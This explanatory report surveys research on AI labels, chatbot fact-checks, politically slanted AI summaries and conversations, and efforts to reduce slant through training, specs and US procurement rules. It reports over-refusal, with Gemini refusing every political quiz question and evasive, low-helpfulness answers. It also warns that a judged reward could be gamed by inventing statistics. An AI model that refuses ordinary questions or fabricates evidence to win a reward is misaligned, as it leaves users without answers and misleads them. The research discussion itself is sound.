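Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, ran a test with more realistic information. The test relies on order not affecting a rational reader's conclusion. If a party's endorsement doubles the odds that a policy is good and an argument triples them, a rational reader ends up with six times the original odds whichever comes first. The order should matter for motivated readers, because knowing that the party backs the policy gives them a reason to dismiss later arguments against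 it.

Little and Nunnari had participants read about real American ballot propositions, with a party endorsement shown either before or after the arguments. Participants rated arguments that fitted their party's position as more persuasive, which many earlier researchers would have taken as a sign of motivated reasoning. But the order made no difference to their conclusions. When participants instead had to argue for or against a proposition, it mattered a lot whether they learned their side before or after reading the information. Among those who learned it afterwards, participants who argued in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those who argued against. Among those who learned it beforehand, the gap was nearly 12%.

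The two results can be reconciled because Thaler asked about subjects the parties have fought over for decades, while the propositions had supporters and opponents in both parties. Participants considering the propositions may therefore have had little at stake until they had to argue. Motive probably explains part of the partisan gap on the most contested subjects, and different starting beliefs explain much of the rest.

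The evidence is mixed on whether clever people are more politically biased, which might be expected if people reasoned mainly to defend their side. Sultan and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking were slightly more inclined to judge claims true when they fitted their politics. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared how people changed their beliefs with how they would have changed them under Bayes' rule. Analytical thinkers came closer to the rule, with little sign that they were more politically biased. This second approach suits the question better because it takes account of people's prior beliefs about politics, which may be firmer among clever people.

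Inattention alone may explain some of readers' mistakes. PsyPost's *How unexpected news angles help partisan readers spot misinformation* (2026) describes an experiment in which partisans read stories from outlets with a known slant. When a story took the outlet's usual line, they thought little about it and missed the false claim. They were better at spotting the false claim when the story went against that line.

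### The effect of an AI byline

Researchers test whether readers distrust AI by showing them the same text with different labels. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines in versions written by people or by ChatGPT. An "AI-generated" label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a "false" label. The AI label's effect held whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it.

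When neither was labeled, the participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human ones, so the AI writing itself doesn't seem to make readers more doubtful. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (2026) reports a similar result from 27 European countries, where the average credibility rating was 2.40 for AI-written headlines and 2.34 for human-written ones.

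Altay and Gilardi's second experiment helps explain why the label "AI-generated" lowers ratings. The label had no clear effect when participants learned that it meant AI had polished the style or written a first draft. It lowered ratings when they learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, or when they got no explanation. Without an explanation, readers apparently assume that no person was involved.

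Readers also judge a full article about a policy to be less accurate when it is labeled as AI-generated. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article on universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The statement lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. The effect was no larger for an article that gave only the policy's benefits than for one that also gave its costs. It was smaller among people who had just read a short explanation of generative AI, so it may shrink as the technology becomes more familiar. The survey took place in mid-2024, when 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure.

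In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and attributed it to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. The three groups did not differ significantly in how accurate they judged the message to be. The word "expert" may have offset some of the usual distrust of AI. They also chose the sample size to detect a gap of three points out of 100 in policy support, so they could easily have missed an effect on accuracy judgements as small as the one Altay and Gilardi found.

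Reviews of this research seem to disagree for a similar reason. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (2026) covers 47 studies and finds mostly null or conditional effects on credibility, but a 2026 meta-analysis of 31 studies by Kim, Lee and Park found a small but statistically significant credibility penalty. If the true effect is small, many single studies will miss it, so counting their individual results will suggest no effect even though pooling their data shows one. Kim and colleagues also found a larger penalty when a person had actually written the text labelled as AI-written, so mislabelling human work may do the most harm.

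If an AI label slightly lowered belief in true and false claims alike, it would not make readers worse at telling them apart. In an experiment with 433 people, described by The Debrief, an AI label made accurate posts about health and food safety less credible and false ones more credible, which is more worrying. The posts weren't political, and Altay and Gilardi found no such reversal in a much larger experiment with news headlines.

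### Fact-checks from the other side's chatbot

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested whether people accept fact-checks from a chatbot whose politics they don't share. They built two versions of a chatbot on GPT-5.1 with live web search. The left-leaning version was instructed to convey left-leaning principles and could search only left-leaning outlets, such as the *Guardian* and the *Huffington Post*. The right-leaning version had the opposite instructions and used outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both began each answer with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", and cited a fact-checking site where possible.

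The 132 headlines were all recent, half true and half false. A separate group of Americans had rated which party each headline would help, and the researchers picked equal numbers for each side. The 705 participants each rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5. They then asked a chatbot as many questions as they liked about each headline and rated their trust in it again. In the first experiment, 412 people used a left-leaning chatbot for four headlines and a right-leaning one for the other four. In the second, 293 people chose one of the two chatbots to use for all eight. Among them, 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

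The table gives the average change in trust after each kind of verdict.

| Headline and verdict | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts moved participants' trust in the right direction, even when the chatbot's politics were opposed to their own. Most participants had noticed which way each version leaned, so a failure to notice doesn't fully explain this result.

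The chatbot's politics mattered only in the first experiment, and only for true headlines that favoured the other side. He and colleagues measured how far each participant was from the headline and from the chatbot on a seven-point political scale. In their model for true headlines, each extra point of distance from the chatbot changes the gain in trust by

0.099 − 0.051 × (distance from the headline)

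For a headline four points away, the effect is about −0.1 per point, so a chatbot three points further from the reader would raise trust by about 0.3 less, a third of the average gain from a correct verdict. When He and colleagues compared groups directly, the only significant difference was between chatbots at a moderate distance from the reader and those far away. Chatbots close to the reader had no clear advantage. The second experiment could hardly test the effect, because most people had picked a chatbot on their own side. For false headlines, the chatbot's politics made no difference in either experiment.

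Wrong verdicts also changed people's minds. Readers' trust in a true headline fell about as much when the chatbot called it false as it rose when the chatbot called it true. A chatbot that got half of the true headlines wrong would therefore leave average trust in them roughly unchanged. The verdict "unverifiable" usually lowered trust too, and in the first experiment it did so even for true headlines, as if readers took it to mean "probably false". The figures for wrong verdicts are less certain because the chatbots made few mistakes, and probably made them on confusing headlines where readers were also easier to sway.

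The experiments may understate how much politics matters outside the laboratory. Both versions of the chatbot had to consult fact-checkers such as Snopes, and both judged most headlines correctly, so they usually differed in tone and sources but not in their verdicts. Participants also had to use the chatbot, whereas people at home can ignore one they dislike. Finally, participants gave their second rating right after reading a verdict, when some may have felt expected to follow it.

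### Human fact-checks compared

Human fact-checks work in much the same way, according to the research He and colleagues review. Most studies find that corrections move supporters of both parties towards the truth, though some found that warnings on Facebook and Twitter had less effect on Republicans. Corrections rarely strengthen the false belief, and Martel and Rand found that warning labels work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. *The Fairest Test*, a researcher's account of studies done with Ethan Porter and Tom Wood during the pandemic, reports the same pattern, which surprised the researcher, who was trained to expect motivated reasoning. However, the effects are often modest and can fade.

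People also follow human fact-checkers' mistakes. A mistaken warning lowers trust in accurate news, which researchers call the tainted truth effect. The chatbots' wrong verdicts on true headlines had the same effect.

The experiments by He and colleagues did not include a human fact-checker, so they can't show whether a chatbot convinces people more or less than a person would. The researchers suggest that people may see machines as objective, which would explain why the chatbot's politics mattered so little. In earlier work, Horne found that among people with little trust in news organisations, warnings attributed to AI lowered trust more than warnings from other sources. This finding is compatible with the penalty for AI bylines, because a reader can distrust news written by a machine and still prefer a machine to journalists for judging whether news is accurate.

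Fact-checks by chatbots do not always help readers. In 2024 DeVerna and colleagues showed people screenshots of ChatGPT's fact-checks, which did not make them better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. That version of ChatGPT had no web search and labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true. The chatbots in the study by He and colleagues labelled 80–91% of true headlines as true, and this difference in accuracy probably explains much of the difference in results.

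Human fact-checkers can examine only a few claims, so some false headlines carry no warning. People become more likely to believe these headlines when other false ones do carry a warning, which is known as the implied truth effect. A chatbot can check any headline a reader asks about, but checking more headlines also means making more mistakes. The right-leaning chatbot in He and colleagues' study would fail to confirm between 140 and 200 of every 1,000 true headlines.

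## Can an accurate but slanted text change readers' opinions?

An accurate but slanted text can change readers' opinions, though the measured effects are small. Fact-checkers can't correct such a text because it contains no false claims. Chatbots that researchers tell to argue for one side have much larger effects, but people rarely have conversations like that unless somebody sets them up.

### Four versions of two protests

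The most direct test is *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), which had 1,912 Americans read about two events. In February 1919, 65,000 workers in Seattle walked out in the first general strike in the United States. In 1968, student groups called the Third World Liberation Front campaigned for universities to teach the histories of people of colour, and their campaign led to ethnic studies departments.

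Each participant read about both events in one of four versions. One version came from Wikipedia, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it liberal or conservative answers to survey questions so that it would write from that point of view. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether teaching should advance social justice. On the opinion scale, 3 is moderate and 4 is somewhat liberal.

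| Version | Average opinion (1 to 5, higher is more liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| Default AI | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| Liberal AI | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| Conservative AI | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries raised the average by 0.1 points, the same change as if one reader in ten had moved a full point and the rest hadn't moved. A randomly chosen reader of the default version would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the version made no difference. For the liberal version, the figure is about 58%. Shu and colleagues describe the default version's effect as a shift from a moderate to a somewhat liberal stance, which makes it sound larger than it is because the two averages just happen to fall on either side of 3.5.

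### Why the effect disappears within each group

Shu and colleagues also analysed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately. The liberal summaries moved all three groups about 0.2 points to the left. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives, who moved 0.17 points to the right. The default summaries had no detectable effect on any group, which is odd because they shifted readers as a whole.

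Small groups are a likely explanation. About 480 people read each version, so if the three ideologies were equally common, each comparison had only about 160 readers per version. If the default summaries moved every group by 0.1 points, each comparison would detect the shift only about one time in four, and all three would miss it more than 40% of the time.

The overall effect could also be partly due to chance. Suppose liberals score one point higher than conservatives on average, and the group that read the default version happened to have five percentage points more liberals and five fewer conservatives than the group that read Wikipedia. That alone would raise its average by 0.05 points, half of the observed effect. A further analysis moderately supported the conclusion that there was no effect within any group, which counts somewhat against the idea that the groups were too small to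 reveal one. The default summaries probably did move readers slightly, but the reported figures imply a margin of error from about 0.01 to 0.19 points, so the true effect could be close to zero.

### Readers remember more from AI summaries

In *Generating the Past* (2025), the same team (Karell, Shu and colleagues) tested how many facts readers remember. In their first study, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either a ChatGPT summary or a blog post by experts. Those who read the summary scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on factual questions, which means a random summary reader would outscore a random blog reader roughly 63% of the time. However, the researchers had given ChatGPT the questions and answers beforehand to make sure its summary covered them, which may have helped it present those facts clearly.

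The second study avoided this problem by using questions that every version of the text answered. ChatGPT's advantage over Wikipedia was again 0.48 standard deviations. The study used the same two events, four versions and number of readers as the opinion experiment, so the two papers appear to report different results from one experiment. Readers of the slanted summaries also remembered more than Wikipedia's readers, and labeling the text as AI-written made no significant difference. The AI summaries had shorter sentences and were easier to read, which may be why people remembered more. But Karell and colleagues tested readers on only three facts per event, immediately after they had read the text.

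A slanted summary can therefore leave readers better informed, and a quiz on the facts wouldn't show that it had also changed their opinions. The recall results also suggest another explanation for the default version's effect. Both protests supported left-wing causes, so readers who learned more about what the strikers and students wanted might have become more sympathetic to them even without slanted wording.

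Comparing the liberal and conservative AI versions largely avoids this problem, because the same model wrote both. Their averages differ by 0.31 points, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. This is the experiment's best evidence that slant changes opinions, but it concerns slant the researchers requested, not the slant ChatGPT's users get by default.

### What two events can support

The experiment tested readers on summaries of only two protests, both left-wing, so its results don't show how readers would respond to an AI summary of a tax revolt or an anti-abortion march. Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarise many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black riots, and it tended to frame those in a liberal way too. But they did not measure how those summaries affected readers.

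GPT-4o is several generations old, and newer models may frame the same events differently. The experiment used Wikipedia as its baseline, so it shows that GPT-4o's summaries left readers with more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's did, but not which summaries better reflected the weight of the evidence. It measured opinions on issues closely tied to the events, and a person can become slightly more sympathetic to strikes without changing how they vote.

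### Conversations with slanted models

People often discuss politics with a chatbot instead of reading a single summary. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), 695 registered voters discussed the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. Another 240 voters wrote down their own thoughts instead. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three tended to support Biden.

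Voters divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and his lead among the voters rose from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead grew more because anyone who moved from 50 to 51 counted as a new Biden voter. Comparing these voters with the people who wrote down their thoughts gives a better measure of the models' effect, which was 1.5 to 2.3 points of Biden's share. Neutral voters moved the most, from 50 to 54.2. Some Trump supporters came to support him more strongly and complained about the chatbot's politics.

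Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found no such effect in a larger experiment. They had 1,523 Americans discuss proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes, for three minutes each, with models whose answers to survey questions on that topic leaned strongly left or right. When the researchers told the models only to stay on topic and behave naturally, users' opinions moved 0.2 percentage points away from the model's side, a change indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error excluded even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Telling the models to argue for a side increased their effect by 10.6 points.

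The two results may differ because a model's lean in a survey doesn't always show in conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues also collected several models' answers to political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT, and LLM judges rated 64% to 81% of each model's answers as neutral. Potter and colleagues asked their models about two famous candidates, and the models visibly favoured one. Neither experiment held the facts constant, so false statements could have contributed to any effect.

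In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer as a "radical left" Democrat, a "radical right" Republican or a neutral citizen, without telling it to persuade anyone. The 299 participants did not know which version they were talking to. In one task, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans, with the model as an adviser. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. After talking to the liberal version, Republicans raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

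The slanted advisers used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as security or fairness. This resembles the framing in the historical summaries. The effects are harder to compare because an adviser recommends a decision and a historical summary doesn't. Nearly half of the participants also asked the model for its opinion on the budget, so they were inviting its influence.

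### Do warnings weaken the influence?

Readers might discount a slanted chatbot if they knew about its slant. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Some participants first read a warning. ChatGPT then tried to persuade each participant in three exchanges, under instructions not to make up evidence.

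| Warning | Average fall in agreement with the belief (0 to 4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT's training text favours the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus its chief executive's links to that party and a photo of him with one of its politicians | 0.86 |

The partisan warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, while a general warning that AI can be biased had almost no effect. The strongest warning made participants write and argue more, and it reduced persuasion among supporters of both parties. The true reduction may be larger than 28%, because some of the measured drop in belief would probably have happened without any conversation. People selected for holding a belief often report a weaker version when asked again, and the experiment couldn't separate this effect from persuasion because everyone in it talked to ChatGPT.

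The warnings also had a drawback, because ChatGPT was arguing for the experts' view. A warning that makes people resist a slanted answer can also make them resist a correct one. It gives them a reason to distrust the source but doesn't help them notice what the answer left out.

Noticing the slant unaided may not help much either. In the budget experiment and a similar task on obscure policies, about 54% of the people who used a slanted model recognised its bias, but it influenced them about as much as the others. Fisher and colleagues caution that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. People who notice bias may also differ in other ways from those who don't, a problem DiGiuseppe and Robison avoided by assigning their warnings at random. But their result seems at odds with the finding that readers often accept fact-checks from a chatbot on the other side, possibly because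 a fact-check gives a verdict on a single headline, while their chatbot argued against an opinion people held.

### How long do the effects last?

All the experiments described so far measured opinions immediately afterwards. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed people for longer on a chatbot service they had built. In a side test, they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version improved users' opinions of social media by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. More than half of the effect apparently lasted, though both figures have wide margins of error.

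Karell suggests in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that the effects of slanted summaries "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The main experiment by Velez and colleagues gives little support for this. For eight weeks, their chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, and weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect. By comparison, a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

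The secret campaign had few chances to work. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, 40% of its targets never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the campaign had no effect on those users, it shifted the others' opinions by about 0.06 standard deviations. Users had only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income on average, so the experiment can't rule out a larger cumulative effect on someone who asks about politics every day.

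### Small effects on many people

A small average effect can decide a close vote. Suppose a million people vote on a ballot measure, a fifth of them ask a chatbot about it, and its slant moves 1% of the people who ask from "no" to "yes". Those 2,000 people change the margin by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. That would change only a very close result, but an advertiser would have to pay to get the same shift.

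The effect of slanted texts on national opinion depends on which way they lean as well as how far. American newspapers lean different ways, largely because their local readers do, so some of their effects should cancel out. But a few companies' chatbots serve the whole country, and most of these chatbots lean the same way. Stray and colleagues found that liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model they tested except Grok.

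The effect also depends on what people would otherwise have read or watched. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that Fox News, introduced in 1996, persuaded 3–8% of its viewers to vote Republican. A regular Fox viewer who starts asking a mildly liberal chatbot about politics might get a more balanced set of sources, while somebody who switches from Wikipedia might not.

Slant probably matters most when people ask about an unfamiliar subject, such as an obscure ballot measure. The secret campaign for and against basic income struggled because the subject seldom came up, but a voter who asks what a measure would do has already raised the subject. Neutral voters also shifted their views the most in the conversations about Biden and Trump. An undecided voter may read only one summary before voting.

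## Can slant be reduced without making answers less accurate?

Slant can probably be reduced without making answers less accurate, but the people testing remedies have mostly measured balance, not accuracy. Developers can make a chatbot treat the two sides more alike by training it, instructing it or changing the text it draws on. None of these methods guarantees that its answers stay accurate, because a chatbot can also become more balanced by presenting a false claim as if it were as credible as a true one.

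### Rewarding equal treatment

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* is the most direct attempt to train slant out of a model. It targets slant that a reader can't see in a single answer. For example, the researchers asked GPT-5.5 the same critical question about Christianity and about Islam. The model wrote a ten-point indictment of Christianity. For Islam, it declined to help with a blanket attack on "Islam or any religion" and offered a narrower critique instead.

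To measure this, the researchers chose 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to describe both subjects in a pair as good, bad, right and wrong, using five phrasings. An LLM judge compared the tone and framing of the two answers. It also rated helpfulness, meaning how fully each answer did what the user had asked, because a model can treat both subjects evenly by evading both. Claude 3 Opus, an old model, had the most even tone of any company's model (49%) but by far the lowest helpfulness score (24%).

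The training uses 1,000 prompts on subjects from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half are requests to praise or criticize something, such as stricter gun laws, and a judge scores the answers to these only for helpfulness. The other half are "Tell me about" followed by a subject. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes two reference answers in advance, one as a secret left-wing activist and one as a secret right-wing activist, with instructions to seem neutral and make no incorrect claims.

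The judge then places the trained model's answer on a scale from 1 (as left-wing as the first reference answer) to 5 (as right-wing as the second). An answer earns 4 points for a score of 3, 2 points for a score of 2 or 4, and 1 point for a score of 1 or 5. The judge also checks whether the answer reaches a real conclusion, and the reward is the points multiplied by the result of that check.

| | Evasive or broken (0) | Vague conclusion (1) | Real conclusion (3) |
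|---|---|---|---|
| Strong slant (1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Mild slant (2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced (4) | 0 | 4 | 12 |

Because the scores are multiplied, an answer that dodges the question gets no reward. A mildly slanted answer with a real conclusion gets a higher reward than a balanced one that ends by calling the issue complex. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the training program makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

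The researchers applied this to Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba.

| Model | Even tone | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 21% | 52% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 62% | 95% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39% | 64% |

The trained model had an advantage over the commercial ones because some of the test prompts closely resemble its training prompts. But it also improved from 82% to 98% even-handed on Anthropic's mirror-image requests, which are worded differently. Judges from four companies all ranked it first overall, though their scores for its tone ranged from 45% to 62%. Even the judge that gave the highest score found some asymmetry in more than a third of the pairs.

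Training also made the model's policy preferences more moderate. They moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where a simulated Joe Biden scores −9.4 and a simulated Mitt Romney, a moderate Republican, scores +9.5.

### Did the trained model stay accurate?

The researchers did not test whether the model's answers were true. The training may still preserve accuracy, because both reference answers are supposed to be accurate. If they are, the training rewards a position between two true accounts that differ in their framing and selection of facts. The researchers also argue that the method leaves consensus positions alone, since it targets only the gap between left-wing and right-wing framings.

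The helpfulness scores are more worrying. To score 4 out of 5, an answer to a request for praise or criticism needs specific evidence such as dates, statistics or court cases, but the judge isn't instructed to check it. A score of 3 gives a reward of −0.5 and a score of 4 gives +1, so a model could turn a penalty into a reward by inventing a plausible statistic. Small models may be especially prone to this because they store fewer facts than large ones.

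The test can also penalise accuracy, as Anthropic's can, because the evidence for the two sides isn't always equally strong. For example, this test pairs veganism with the carnivore diet. If the research supports one of these diets better than the other, the judge could mark down an accurate model for being more sceptical of the diet with weaker support.

The researchers could easily check for a loss of accuracy by giving the model the same factual quiz before and after training and counting the errors that favor each side. If the total rose, the training would have made the answers more balanced but less accurate.

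### Developers' policies

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. By October 2025 the document included the principle "Seek the truth together", which OpenAI summarised as keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. An earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, also committed OpenAI to "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions.

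OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that on 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Two of these are relevant to political neutrality, which is not itself one of the five. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. A chatbot that left out the evidence against its preferred policy would fail to support human agency even if it said nothing false.

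The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec probably changes little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged it similar to the previous one in philosophy and in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That is a serious weakness for political questions, where the hard part is often deciding whether a dispute is real.

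A written policy also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI had its objectivity principle well before GPT-5.5 gave mostly one-sided answers in the *Washington Post*'s test. Its models haven't become steadily more even, either. Across the two consistency scores, GPT-5 averaged 65%, GPT-5.2 averaged 43% and GPT-5.5 averaged 57%.

### Telling a model to be neutral

Anthropic publishes Claude's standing instructions on its website. If a user asks Claude to defend a political position, it should give the best case that the position's defenders would make, attribute it to them, and end with opposing views or disputes about the evidence. It should refuse only for very extreme positions, such as support for political violence. It may decline to share its own opinions on current political debates, as a person might at work.

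*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* compared Claude Opus 4.7 with and without these instructions. The instructions raised its score for even tone from 39% to 51% but lowered its helpfulness score from 64% to 52%, so the average of the two hardly changed. The researchers conclude that prompting alone doesn't remove covert bias.

That conclusion depends on their definition of helpfulness. Anthropic tells Claude to add opposing views, and the judge deducts marks for anything beyond a brief acknowledgement of them. Some of the fall in helpfulness may therefore come from Claude following its instructions. The extra paragraph may annoy a user who wants a speech for a debating contest but be welcome to one who is trying to make up their mind.

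The comparison did not measure accuracy either, and the effect on accuracy could go in either direction. An instruction to mention factual disputes makes an answer more complete when the dispute is real, but when the evidence is settled, it may lead a model to exaggerate a fringe view in order to end with a dispute.

Developers can also have a chatbot refuse to answer political questions. Brookings found that Gemini would not answer any of the questions in two political quizzes, however often the researchers insisted. Refusing is reasonable when a user demands a personal opinion on abortion, but it's a poor response to a question about how many abortions took place last year. The refusal doesn't misinform the user, but it leaves them to find the answer elsewhere.

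### Changing what a chatbot reads

A chatbot that searches the web could fetch pages from both sides before it answers. This should reduce omissions, since articles on one side often contain relevant facts that articles on the other side lack, but only if the model includes relevant facts from both sides in its answer.

Changing a chatbot's sources can have little effect on its slant. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on Perplexity and cites only a few conservative outlets. Yet when Brookings gave it two political quizzes, its answers placed it on the left in both. Its sources were also often irrelevant. When asked about public funding for broadcasters, it cited one article on public broadcasting, two on education, and one each on Trump at the United Nations, a congressional committee and the Chinese Communist Party.

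Showing sources can also mislead readers, though it is otherwise a sensible remedy. Someone who judged Truth Search by its citations would think its answers were conservative and well supported, when they were neither. A source helps readers only if it supports the sentence it is attached to. To show disagreement, a chatbot should also attribute each figure to the group that produced it, so that readers can see whether two studies conflict or measure different things.

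A little evidence suggests that a chatbot can read one-sided sources and still judge claims accurately. The left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots that He, Horne and Nevo built both usually judged headlines correctly. But both could also consult fact-checking sites, so this may hold only where a chatbot has access to decent evidence on the claim.

Balancing sources by their politics is the bigger risk. Grokipedia's sources are further right and less reliable than Wikipedia's, though their politics may not be why they are less reliable. A rule that required equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing pages would have to accept weak pages whenever one side had too few good ones. It would be safer to choose pages for quality and then check whether the answer leaves out a well-supported fact that one side would want to mention.

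### The US government's rules

Since 2025 the American government has used its buying power to demand less slanted models. On 23 July of that year, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy.

The first requirement is truth-seeking, which means a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality, which means a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

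In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memorandum M-26-04, 11 December), White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. The memorandum requires them to write both principles into new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the rules.

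| When | What agencies ask the vendor for |
|---|---|
| Every purchase | A policy on acceptable use; a summary of the model, such as its training, risks and test scores; guidance for users; a way to report bad answers |
| When the agency wants more | System prompts; content filters; training steps that affect accuracy; methods and results of bias tests; any training done abroad; changes made to comply with the rules of any other government |

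Under the memorandum, agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights where possible. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and agencies need not apply it to free open-source models but should check them before use. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) puts this into contract terms. The department issued it on 8 May, about two months after the deadline. Contractors must test their systems for bias, using pairs of mirror-image prompts where feasible, and confirm every year that they still comply. They must also fix, at their own expense, any bias the government identifies, and the department can withhold payment if they don't. For now the rules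 exclude management and operating contracts, because the department hasn't worked out how to apply them to research.

The order forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgments, so a company could argue that a lean its model picked up from web text is not a breach. The department's contract goes further by stating that a system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, whatever the cause.

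Unlike the training and prompting experiments, these contracts call for evidence on both accuracy and balance. Officials should set a minimum accuracy for each purchase. But the department gives no pass mark for neutrality, and contractors run the bias tests themselves. The clause also bans disfavouring any "viewpoint", which conflicts with the truth-seeking requirement if the viewpoint is false, and it does not state which requirement comes first.

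### For and against the rules

Supporters of the rules can point to Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced historically inaccurate images of Nazis and America's founders, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias. A rule against building in such preferences would have improved both accuracy and neutrality. Supporters can also argue that a government serving people of every party shouldn't pay for a chatbot that favours one of them, and that the rules cover only what agencies buy, so companies can still sell slanted models to everyone else.

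Brookings objects that neutrality has no widely accepted definition and that the industry has no shared test for it. It also objects to what the order counts as ideological, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Those terms are politically charged, but they also refer to things that researchers study. Suppose an agency asks a chatbot whether employers treat identical applications differently depending on the applicant's apparent race. A truthful answer has to report the experiments on this, including any that found discrimination. A vendor who feared that an official would call the answer ideological might train the model to omit those experiments.

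This is the most serious objection, because the government that decides whether a model is neutral also decides whether to pay for it. Brookings worries that companies will make their chatbots more conservative to please the administration and call the result neutral. Its quizzes showed such a shift only in Grok, but it ran them in 2025, before agencies had to apply the rules. A Democratic administration could create the same danger by keeping the clause and deciding that a different set of concepts is ideological.

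The disclosure rules are easier to defend than the neutrality standard. Researchers of any politics would like to see a model's system prompt, its bias tests and the changes its developer made to satisfy a foreign government, and developers can publish these without anyone agreeing on what is neutral. Under the memorandum, though, vendors give this information to agencies, and nobody has to make it public.

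### False balance and false consensus

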